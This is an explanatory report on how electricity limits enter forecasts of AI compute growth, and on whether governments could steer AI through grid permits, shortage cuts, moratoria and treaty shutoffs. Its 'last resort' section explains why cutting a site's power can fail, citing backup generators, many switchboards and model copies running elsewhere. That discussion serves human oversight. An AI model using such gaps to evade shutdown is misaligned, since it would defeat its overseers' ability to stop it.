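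## How do power limits enter forecasts of AI progress?

Since a gigawatt site can take over two years to build, developers who want several gigawatts for one training run in 2030 have to plan for them soon. Forecasters estimate how much power such a run will need and whether anyone can supply it. Some also estimate how much more slowly AI would improve if that power were unavailable. This effect is harder to estimate because researchers disagree about how much of AI progress comes from computing capacity.

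### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

A training run's average power is its energy divided by its duration, so growth in power follows from three other growth rates:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

If training compute grows 4-fold a year while hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient and runs become 1.26 times as long, the power needed for a run grows 2.27-fold a year. A forecaster multiplies the power of a recent run by this factor for each year ahead, then compares the result with what power companies and builders could supply.

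EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), a joint project with Epoch AI, uses this method for the largest training runs, starting from about 100 MW in early 2025. The figures are for the peak power of the whole facility, including cooling.

| | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.26× to 1.4× | 1.33× to 1.52× |
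| Length of a run | 1.26× to 1.5× | 1.1× to 1.2× |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2× | 2.2× to 2.9× |

The lower value for efficiency growth is the average of two past trends, 26% a year for AI chips in general and 40% a year for the leading ones. The higher value adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which could bring a one-time doubling of efficiency over five years.

The forecast is mostly above the past trend because of its assumption about run length. Many leading models trained for around 100 days, and EPRI expects developers to resist much longer runs because their rivals release new models every few months. Even if run length grew by 15% a year, a run would last 200 days by 2030. If runs can't get much longer, the same growth in computation requires more chips running at once.

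EPRI drew growth rates at random from these ranges many times. The central result was 2.6-fold growth in power a year, and 80% of the results were between 2.2 and 2.9. This gives 1 to 2 GW for the largest run in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The 2030 range is so wide because growth compounds. Growing 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold leads to about a third more power after one year, but about four times as much after five years.

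The method treats the three growth rates as independent, which they probably are not. A developer that decides against a longer run might build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or settle for a smaller model. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its summary, so it also gives the plain 2.2-fold trend as a baseline. More efficient chips could also lead to more computation instead of lower power. The forecast does not model electricity supply in detail, and EPRI considers it unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

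Slower growth in training compute would lower the forecast most. If compute grew 3-fold a year, with middle values for the other two factors, power would grow 1.8-fold a year and the largest run in 2030 would need only about 2 GW. Cost could cause this slowdown. xAI's first Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and at the recent pace a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions by 2030. EPRI considers it almost certain that growth of 4-fold a year will end by the 2030s.

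Better algorithms could also reduce the need for power, but so far they have not. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 MW of power and around a tenth of the computation used for a comparable American model. After DeepSeek released its next model in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced more spending on AI.

### Total AI power in 2030

The same white paper projects the power capacity of all AI data centers, starting from an assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States.

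| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needs of installed Nvidia chips | 64% | 120 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment, as forecast by Bloomberg | 5% | 60 GW |

In the last two rows, the growth rate is for investment. Capacity grows even when investment is constant, because each year's spending adds new data centers.

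The 10 GW starting point soon looked too low. Growth of 64% from there would have brought the total to about 16 GW by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's count of chips sold puts it at about 30 GW, or 24 GW for chips in operation alone.

If the 30 GW grew by 64% a year, the world total would pass 200 GW by the end of 2029. If the US had half of that, its share would be nearly 110 GW, close to Ostrovsky's estimate of 100 GW for 2030. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025.

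### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2×10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW of facility power.

Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

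27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 = 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW and then estimated how much power a training run could get. US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW, which could grow to 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Other services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company controlled a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. This central estimate was slightly higher than the 6 GW needed, but the uncertainty range ran from 2 to 45 GW.

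The report made similar estimates for other possible limits.

| What limits the run | Largest run possible by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP |
| Minimum time per training step | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

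Epoch AI concluded that power would probably become the first limit, followed by chip production.

Epoch AI's assumptions about power supply have turned out to be cautious. It expected AI capacity in the United States to grow 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. At that rate, capacity would have reached 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. The country probably had about 15 GW by then, if it had half of the 30 GW worldwide. The 3 GW covered only IT power, but including cooling would raise the projection for 2025 to 9 GW at most. Single campuses also reached a gigawatt by 2026, the low end of what Epoch AI considered likely for 2030.

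In mid-2025, training compute was still on course to reach 2×10^29 FLOP for a single run in late 2029, assuming it grows 4.2-fold a year. Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's, which took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's conclusion that power would be the first constraint has proved less accurate, since chip supply was more likely to limit the industry's growth in 2026. But Epoch AI had correctly identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in chip production.

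### Checking the forecasts against record sites

Data on the largest AI sites allow a more direct check, because analysts can see the sites from space, while developers rarely disclose how they train their models. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, and the record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The ratio of these growth rates, 1.4, matches the yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading chips. However, it is not independent evidence of that improvement, because Epoch AI calculates the computing capacity of most sites from their power and the efficiency of each company's usual chips.

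xAI's sites provide a better test because the company disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. In February 2025 Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents on 278 MW, or about 720 per megawatt. By July 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million on 946 MW, or 1,160 per megawatt. That is an improvement of 1.42 times a year. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site implies a slightly higher capacity for Colossus 2, which would make the improvement nearly 1.5 times a year. Either figure supports the estimate of 1.4, though only for one company's sites.

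The trends in power and computing capacity are both uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the power trend to only six records, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. When it randomly varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The same method gave a range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year for computing capacity.

Power demand has recently grown faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of leading AI supercomputers rose from 13 MW in 2019 to 280 MW in 2025, doubling every 13 months (1.9-fold growth a year).

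Growth in power may slow again. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, slightly below the trend. The next three records, all due in the first half of 2028, are 1,676 MW at Meta's Hyperion site, 1,925 MW at New Carlisle and 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Each is about half the trend value. A separate fit to the planned sites gives growth of only 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because it rests on five projected dates and some large projects may be missing from the data.

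Computing capacity may recover sooner than power capacity, because newer chips could make up for much of a temporary shortfall in power. Epoch AI expected no site to be much more capable than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but it expected Hyperion to return to the trend around the start of 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion would then have 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, almost twice as many as Colossus 2.

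These plans are compatible with the lower part of EPRI's forecast. With cooling, the Wisconsin site would need roughly 3 GW in 2028, more than the 1 to 2 GW forecast for the largest run that year. But a company may divide a site among many jobs, so the largest run may not use the whole of the largest site. If the power of the largest site grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2028, one site could supply a 4 GW run in 2030, but a 16 GW run would need several sites until about 2032.

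### How long would a slowdown delay AI?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a developer always has enough chips to use its power and that the length of a training run stays the same. The time needed for a hundredfold rise in compute is:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln (power growth × efficiency growth)

If power grows 2.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, compute grows 3.22-fold a year and the hundredfold rise takes 3.9 years. If power grows 1.3-fold and efficiency growth stays the same, compute grows 1.82-fold and the rise takes 7.7 years. If power grows 1.5-fold, as the planned sites suggest, the rise would take 6.2 years.

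Better algorithms shorten these times because they let developers get the same performance from less computation. Researchers call the actual computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms "effective compute". The table shows the time needed for a hundredfold rise in effective compute, assuming algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the rate the IEA cites.

| Improvement in algorithms | Power grows 2.3× a year | Power grows 1.3× a year | Extra time |
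|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 95% |
| 2.8× a year in both cases | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 35% |
| 2.8× a year, but slower if compute slows | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 95% |

When algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the slowdown in power adds about nine months instead of nearly four years. As a percentage, the extra time falls from 95% to 35% because power accounts for a smaller part of total progress. These percentages are the same for any rise in effective compute.

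The last row assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when developers have less computing power for experiments. If this progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute, algorithms improve only 1.7-fold a year in the slow case and no longer reduce the relative delay. The effect of a power shortage on AI progress therefore depends heavily on what drives improvement in algorithms.

### Models of slower progress

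*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the assumption in the table's last row. The paper predicts the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from the research organization METR. An agent with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

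Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used in training, and A measures how much algorithmic improvements multiply the effect of that computation. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the computation used for experiments, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

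If experiments grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Training and experiments have both grown steadily, and so has the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's.

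In the illustration above, if yearly compute growth fell from 3.22-fold to 1.82-fold, the time horizon would double about every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's projected spending on compute, which grows more slowly after about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays agents with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because agents reach that standard later and more of the progress falls in the slow period. The model would give the same delays if a power shortage, rather than spending, slowed compute growth by the same amount.

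The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each set of results. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Because the test holds algorithms fixed, it also provides little evidence about the second equation. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 cannot confirm the model either, since any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear proportional.

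*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a much smaller delay, using a model in which AI speeds up its own development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. The pace also depends on the capability of the AI systems that help with the research. By the end of the period, their help makes research ten times as productive.

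Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the period takes 18 months at full speed. Solving the model's equation with its published values gives a period of about 32 months if compute stopped growing at the start. With the illustration's growth rates of 3.22-fold and 1.82-fold a year, the period would last 19 and 23 months, a difference of only about a fifth.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates from data. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the tenfold gain in research productivity. The calculation also starts when AI can already automate engineering, and a power shortage before then could delay that start by years.

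Scenarios like this imply a demand for power even when they do not state one. If compute doubles every six months, or 4-fold a year, and efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, power has to grow 2.9-fold a year, faster than it has at the record sites. Anthropic was more explicit in 2025, when it predicted that the largest training runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. Power would have to grow three- to fivefold a year to reach that level from the 100 to 150 MW of early 2025. The largest single site expected in 2027 has about 1.5 GW of IT power, so the run would need the equivalent of two or three such sites.

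### How much does progress depend on compute?

Part of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms have improved. One widely used estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes an argument by Whitfill that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, because the models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute. Spread over 11 years, this correction would lower the yearly improvement only from 2.5-fold to 2-fold. In the illustration, the extra time caused by slower power growth would rise from 38% to 44%, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate in both cases.

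The effect of a power limit on AI progress depends partly on whether new algorithms work equally well at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by comparing older language models with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. If an improvement saves a larger share of computation in large models than in small ones, developers need large amounts of compute to benefit from it fully. A power limit would then reduce both the available compute and the gains from better algorithms.

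Researchers also disagree about whether ideas or experiments are the scarcer input to AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume experiments are scarcer, which rules out a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. In an appendix, they add the number of researchers to the equation for algorithms. The original result still holds if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. But if AI systems can do researchers' work, research labor could grow quickly even while compute grows slowly, and the delay would be smaller.

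Even automated researchers would need chips to run on and would have to test their ideas, so a power limit would probably have some effect on progress. For the next few years, an estimate between the 35% and 95% in the illustration seems more plausible than either extreme, but no published experiment establishes a precise figure.

### Which work would give way first?

A power limit at one site affects the largest training runs first, because inference is much easier to move to other sites.

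A company that is short of power has to choose which work to cut. In its 2025 summary, Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Suppose a company divides 3 GW this way and then loses 20% of it. To protect training and inference, it must cut power for experiments by 0.6 GW, or 60%.

The actual split varies widely between companies. OpenAI was projected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to a news report that EPRI cites. In 2022 Facebook reported that 70% of its AI power capacity went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments, but this may have been before it began to train very large language models. The categories are also unclear. Since final training runs are only a small part of development spending, "training" in the equal split probably includes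 models that developers never release.

Cutting experiments would do little harm to the model a company is training now, but in Whitfill's equations it would slow the improvement of algorithms for later models. Cutting inference would reduce the revenue that pays for chips and research. EPRI cites researcher Ege Erdil's argument that companies should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference, because a better model makes each answer more valuable, and having more customers makes it more worthwhile to train a better model. By that reasoning, a company short of power would reduce both rather than only one.

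A developer with limited power can also carry out its planned training run over a longer period. Extending a run from 100 days to 14 months would allow about four times as much computation at the same power. That would make up for roughly one year of growth in training compute, but a developer could do it only once. Beyond 14 or 15 months, a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms could finish a better model at the same time. If a power shortage also slowed improvements in algorithms, starting later would bring less benefit, and somewhat longer runs could become worthwhile.

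## Can governments steer AI development through its power supply?

A government that limited AI companies' electricity would force them into the same choices as an ordinary shortage. Companies already need official permission to build large data centers, connect them to the grid and run generators, so governments have the means to impose such limits. Nearly all current rules on data centers' electricity are meant to protect the grid, household bills or neighborhoods, but some researchers and politicians want to use control of the power supply to reduce the risks of AI itself.

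### Why power attracts regulators

The most advanced AI models depend on a small number of very large sites, which cannot move and are visible to satellites. Their owners need land-use approval, a grid connection and, for gas turbines, an air permit. Officials can refuse or attach conditions to any of these, using laws and staff they already have.

A site also needs electricity constantly, so a utility can cut off power to chips that a company has already installed, even though an export ban no longer affects them.

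The main alternative to controlling the power supply is controlling AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that countries track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites, so no single site has to be large. Chips are also more closely tied to AI than buildings are, and they come from a narrow supply chain.

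Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a chip supply chain that depends on a few companies. TSMC dominates both chipmaking and packaging. The chain also depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. They also compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

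| | Electricity | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many utilities, or the site's own generators | TSMC for almost all advanced processors |
| Other uses | Nearly everything | Few |
| Mobility | The site stays where it is | A rack fits on a truck |
| When a government can act | Whenever the site is running | Mainly before delivery |
| Reach | Sites on its own territory | Buyers abroad, through export controls |

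The last row matters most between rival countries. The United States can slow China's AI companies by withholding chips, but it has no control over the power supply of a data center in Inner Mongolia. Governments can use power mainly to control sites at home, or to carry out an agreement they have all accepted.

### Approving grid connections

The largest current reform of grid connections in the United States aims to speed them up. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider rules for customers that draw more than 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). The department argued that connecting such customers to the transmission system "falls squarely within" FERC's authority. States usually regulate service to retail customers, and FERC declined to decide whether it has that authority in an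 order that December, as Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* points out.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. It asked them for efficient connection studies, transparent transmission costs, and new services for customers that can reduce their power draw. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site.

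FERC's orders did not change any grid operator's rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also do not cover parts of the country without a regional operator, though FERC left its wider rulemaking open, according to White & Case. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. But commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

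The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The proposals need FERC's approval to take effect. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, already has a faster process that gives a decision within 90 days and offers interruptible service for up to seven years, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

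FERC says its orders will deliver "speed to power", help the country lead the global race on AI and protect other customers from extra costs. A government that wanted to slow AI could use the same approval process, but it would need a different policy.

Texas, whose main grid lies outside most of FERC's authority, has used that process to stop projects. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect. ERCOT, which runs the grid, then paused its first group study of large customers and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power. As of November 28, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted this pause. ERCOT's reports are due by December 10, and the state's utility commission will discuss them on December 17.

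The audit is about an overloaded queue. By August, large users had reportedly asked to connect more than 474 GW in a state whose record demand is a little over 90 GW. In September, ERCOT gave 66.4 GW of projects a conditional place in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from the group study. That month, Texas's utility commission also relaxed some of its plans, dropping a proposed non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to meet startup deadlines, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won November's election for governor, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centers, according to *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Fox 2 Detroit, 2026).

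### Compulsory cuts in a shortage

Texas also has the clearest law on cutting power to data centers. During a long freeze in 2021, millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept their power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, is meant to protect households by making large users share the power cuts, according to an analysis by the Texas Legislature.

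The law, now part of the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025), applies to large customers connected after December 31, 2025. Before such a customer connects, its utility must have a procedure and equipment for cutting the customer's power during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. According to Utility Dive, the customers affected are large and non-critical, including data centers.

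Before ERCOT orders blackouts, and once it has used nearly all its other reserves, it may have utilities tell large customers to start their backup generators or reduce their draw, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary. Under the Texas Legislature's bill, the customer still has to obey pollution limits. In July 2026, Texas also gave officials the power to order a data center to disconnect from the grid if it trips offline during brief grid disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

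PJM tried to go further by planning to cut off new large users first in an emergency unless they brought matching generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that non-critical data centers should lose power before ordinary customers but said states have to write such rules (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

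The decision suggests that a power rule aimed at AI risk would face legal obstacles in the US. If a grid operator cannot single out large new users to prevent blackouts, it would have even more trouble singling out those that train advanced models. Congress or a state legislature would probably have to grant the operator that authority.

Short power cuts have little effect on the pace of AI development. A three-day blackout takes up less than 1% of a year, and a training run can resume from its last checkpoint.

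### Reporting duties

To make data centers more efficient, the European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy and water use, waste heat and use of renewable power each year. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission publishes totals rather than figures for individual sites, and operators do not have to disclose which models they train.

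On October 12, 2026, PJM started a registry of large loads, which are customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site. Utilities have to report these customers so that PJM can plan for them. The registry is the main part of PJM's plan that remained after FERC's decision.

A government could learn from either duty where the declared large sites are and who runs them. That would help anyone writing AI rules, and an added question about the number and type of AI chips would take operators little effort to answer. A company that wanted to hide a site could lie or stay below the threshold, so a regulator would also need ways to find undeclared sites.

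### Conditions on supplying one's own power

Some governments let a data center connect to the grid only if it brings its own power supply. Under a policy Ireland adopted in December 2025, a new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its requested demand. It must also eventually cover at least 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. The policy is meant to keep the grid reliable and limit emissions. Some US states now require developers to bring their own power too, and Arshad cites a Delaware measure from August 2026.

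Regulators can keep some control over a site beside its own power plant. In July 2026 Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that the data center quickly reduce its power draw in grid emergencies (Wilden, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, 2026). In PJM's region, FERC has required three new kinds of grid service for customers that generate power next door and limit how much they take from the grid. It largely upheld that decision in June 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026).

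### Local bans and moratoria

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Rosebud Consulting, cited by Fox 2 Detroit, instead counted 44 restrictive measures that passed that month, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

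Many of the measures are narrower than the bans described in headlines. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, limits a site's electrical demand, typically to 25 MW. Some measures last only 180 days. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a stricter measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the measures will mostly affect later ones.

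Voters mainly had local reasons for opposing data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organizer in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door. The concern about costs has some basis. A Cornell University study of four US grids, reported by Arshad, found that data centers paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025.

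The measures don't affect gigawatt sites already running elsewhere. They may help the owners of those sites, because a data center with approvals and power becomes more valuable when rivals find it harder to build. A developer blocked in one town can also try another. Local bans could slow the whole industry only if they covered most places with spare power, and even then they would affect email servers as much as AI training.

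### Switching chips off under a treaty

Some draft international agreements would use power shutoffs to stop dangerous AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory point to a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues that would gather AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors check what the chips are doing. If the inspectors cannot be confident that the work is allowed, the operator must power the hardware off, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

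This rule avoids the hardest part of verification. An inspector who wants to know what 10,000 chips are computing may need access to secret code and data. Confirming that the chips are off takes far less access, because a chip without power cannot train or run any model. The rule also gives the operator a reason to cooperate. A 1 GW facility with 400,000 GB200s could earn $20 billion a year at the rental prices used earlier, so every idle day would cost the operator about $55 million.

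The same cost gives governments a reason to resist. A country might agree to the clause but refuse to idle its most valuable sites in a dispute, especially if it suspects a rival of hiding chips. The clause also covers only chips in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the whole arrangement to be technically sufficient but do not assess the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

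A partial cut would be a weaker measure. If a treaty reduced a site to 20% of its normal power, the operator could leave all its chips idling or run about a fifth of them at full speed. To decide which chips run, inspectors would have to switch off particular racks or control the chips directly. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include "kill switches" in the hardware for this purpose.

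### A data center moratorium on safety grounds

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. The similar safety argument is that if AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers can make them safe, slower growth in computing would allow more time for research and legislation. A ban on construction is also easy to enforce, since officials can check a building site without knowing anything about the models a company plans to train.

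The growth rates from the forecasting section give a rough idea of how much time this could gain. If every country froze the power available to AI, and companies kept replacing old chips with new ones in the same buildings, computing capacity would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.22-fold.

| For a hundredfold rise in effective compute | Power keeps growing | Power frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
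| Algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year | 2.1 years | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 2.1 years | 7.3 years | 5.2 years |

A delay of one to five years could be valuable if governments and researchers used it well. The calculation assumes that companies replace all their chips often enough to keep up with the best new models. The delay would be longer if they replaced them more slowly, but companies could shorten it by moving power from serving customers' requests to training.

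A worldwide freeze also goes far beyond anything governments have proposed. If only the United States imposed a moratorium, developers could build in other countries, although few places can supply several gigawatts soon. Chip factories would also keep running, so companies could stockpile chips and install them as soon as the moratorium ended, causing a jump in computing capacity. Limiting chip production as well would prevent this, but Taiwan, South Korea and other producers would have to agree.

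### Cutting the supply as a last resort

If an AI system were causing serious harm and its developer could not or would not stop it, a government might order its power to be cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even when every other check is inconclusive. Their scheme gathers all chips in controlled facilities, so the operator could cut power to a whole facility from a single point.

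The effect of cutting power to a real site depends on where it is cut. If a utility disconnects the site at the substation, backup batteries and generators keep it running. A switch inside the building, between the power sources and the racks, would cut both grid and backup power. But Meta's 150 MW site had about 60 main switchboards, so someone would have to switch off each one or install a common control.

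An attacker or a rival government could use a remote control for all of a site's power sources to disable the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggests that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action.

Abruptly cutting power to a gigawatt site could also disturb the grid. With a few minutes' warning, the operator could lower the chips' draw gradually, but a government that fears the operator or the AI system might not want to give that warning.

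Cutting power to a data center stops only what runs there. If the developer has copied the finished model to other data centers, the copies will keep working. Cutting power is therefore more effective against a training run, which needs a large cluster, than against a finished model that can run on a few servers. A government that relied on this measure would need to know beforehand where the copies are, which chips they could use and who can switch those chips off.

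### What a power rule misses

An electricity meter measures how much power a site uses, not what the power is used for. A 50 MW draw could come from training a dangerous model, answering chatbot questions or analyzing scans for hospitals. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely to be difficult to distinguish chips' activities using measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide them. A rule based on power alone would therefore have to treat all these uses the same.

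Cutting a data center's power can do the most harm to users the government isn't targeting. A training run can resume later with little lost but time, while a hospital that relies on a cloud service at the same site loses that service immediately unless the provider can move it elsewhere. The risk is smaller at sites built for a single AI developer, but those sites also serve customers.

On-site power plants give the grid operator less control over a data center. A site with enough gas turbines can run while it waits for a grid connection, and can keep running if the utility cuts it off. Rules that make developers bring their own power encourage on-site plants, although a government can still control such a site in other ways. In September 2026, seven weeks after the grid pause began, Texas also halted the environmental permits that data centers had applied for, and that pause lasted until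 mid-November. Officials can also interrupt the fuel supply to gas turbines, which is easier than interrupting solar power.

Projects can also stay below a rule's threshold. The table shows how many GB200s would fit under each current or proposed threshold, at 1.8 kW of IT power or 2.5 kW of facility power each.

| Threshold | Where it appears | GB200s that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW of IT power | EU reporting duty | 280 |
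| 20 MW | US Energy Department's proposal | 8,000 |
| 25 MW | Many of the local ballot measures | 10,000 |
| 50 MW | FERC's suggested definition for PJM | 20,000 |
| 75 MW | Texas Senate Bill 6 | 30,000 |

A site just under the 25 MW limit could do about as much computing as 24,000 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, it would take four months to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the amount used for a recent leading model. A developer that needed more computing could link several such sites.

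Better chips and algorithms weaken any fixed threshold over time. To hold constant what a site can do, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year:

threshold for the same computing = P₀ ÷ 1.4^t

threshold for the same model performance = P₀ ÷ (1.4 × 2.8)^t

Here P₀ is the original threshold and t is the number of years. After three years, a 50 MW threshold would have to fall to 18 MW to allow the same amount of computing. It would have to fall to 0.8 MW to allow only the same model performance, assuming algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year. At that level, the rule would also cover many factories and hospitals.

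As dangerous models require less computing, chip rules become harder to enforce too, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that they hold up better than limits on power. Inspectors can track each chip from the factory, so a smaller cluster does not escape detection just because it uses little power. Enforcement still becomes more expensive, since more groups could afford enough chips to break the rules.

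### Power rules alone and beside chip controls

A power rule alone could slow AI development if it covered most of the world's large sites. It could also make owners declare those sites, and it would give officials a way to stop a known site whose operator cooperates. But it would slow useful computing as much as dangerous computing, and it would do little against a hostile country or a developer that spreads its work over small sites with their own generators.

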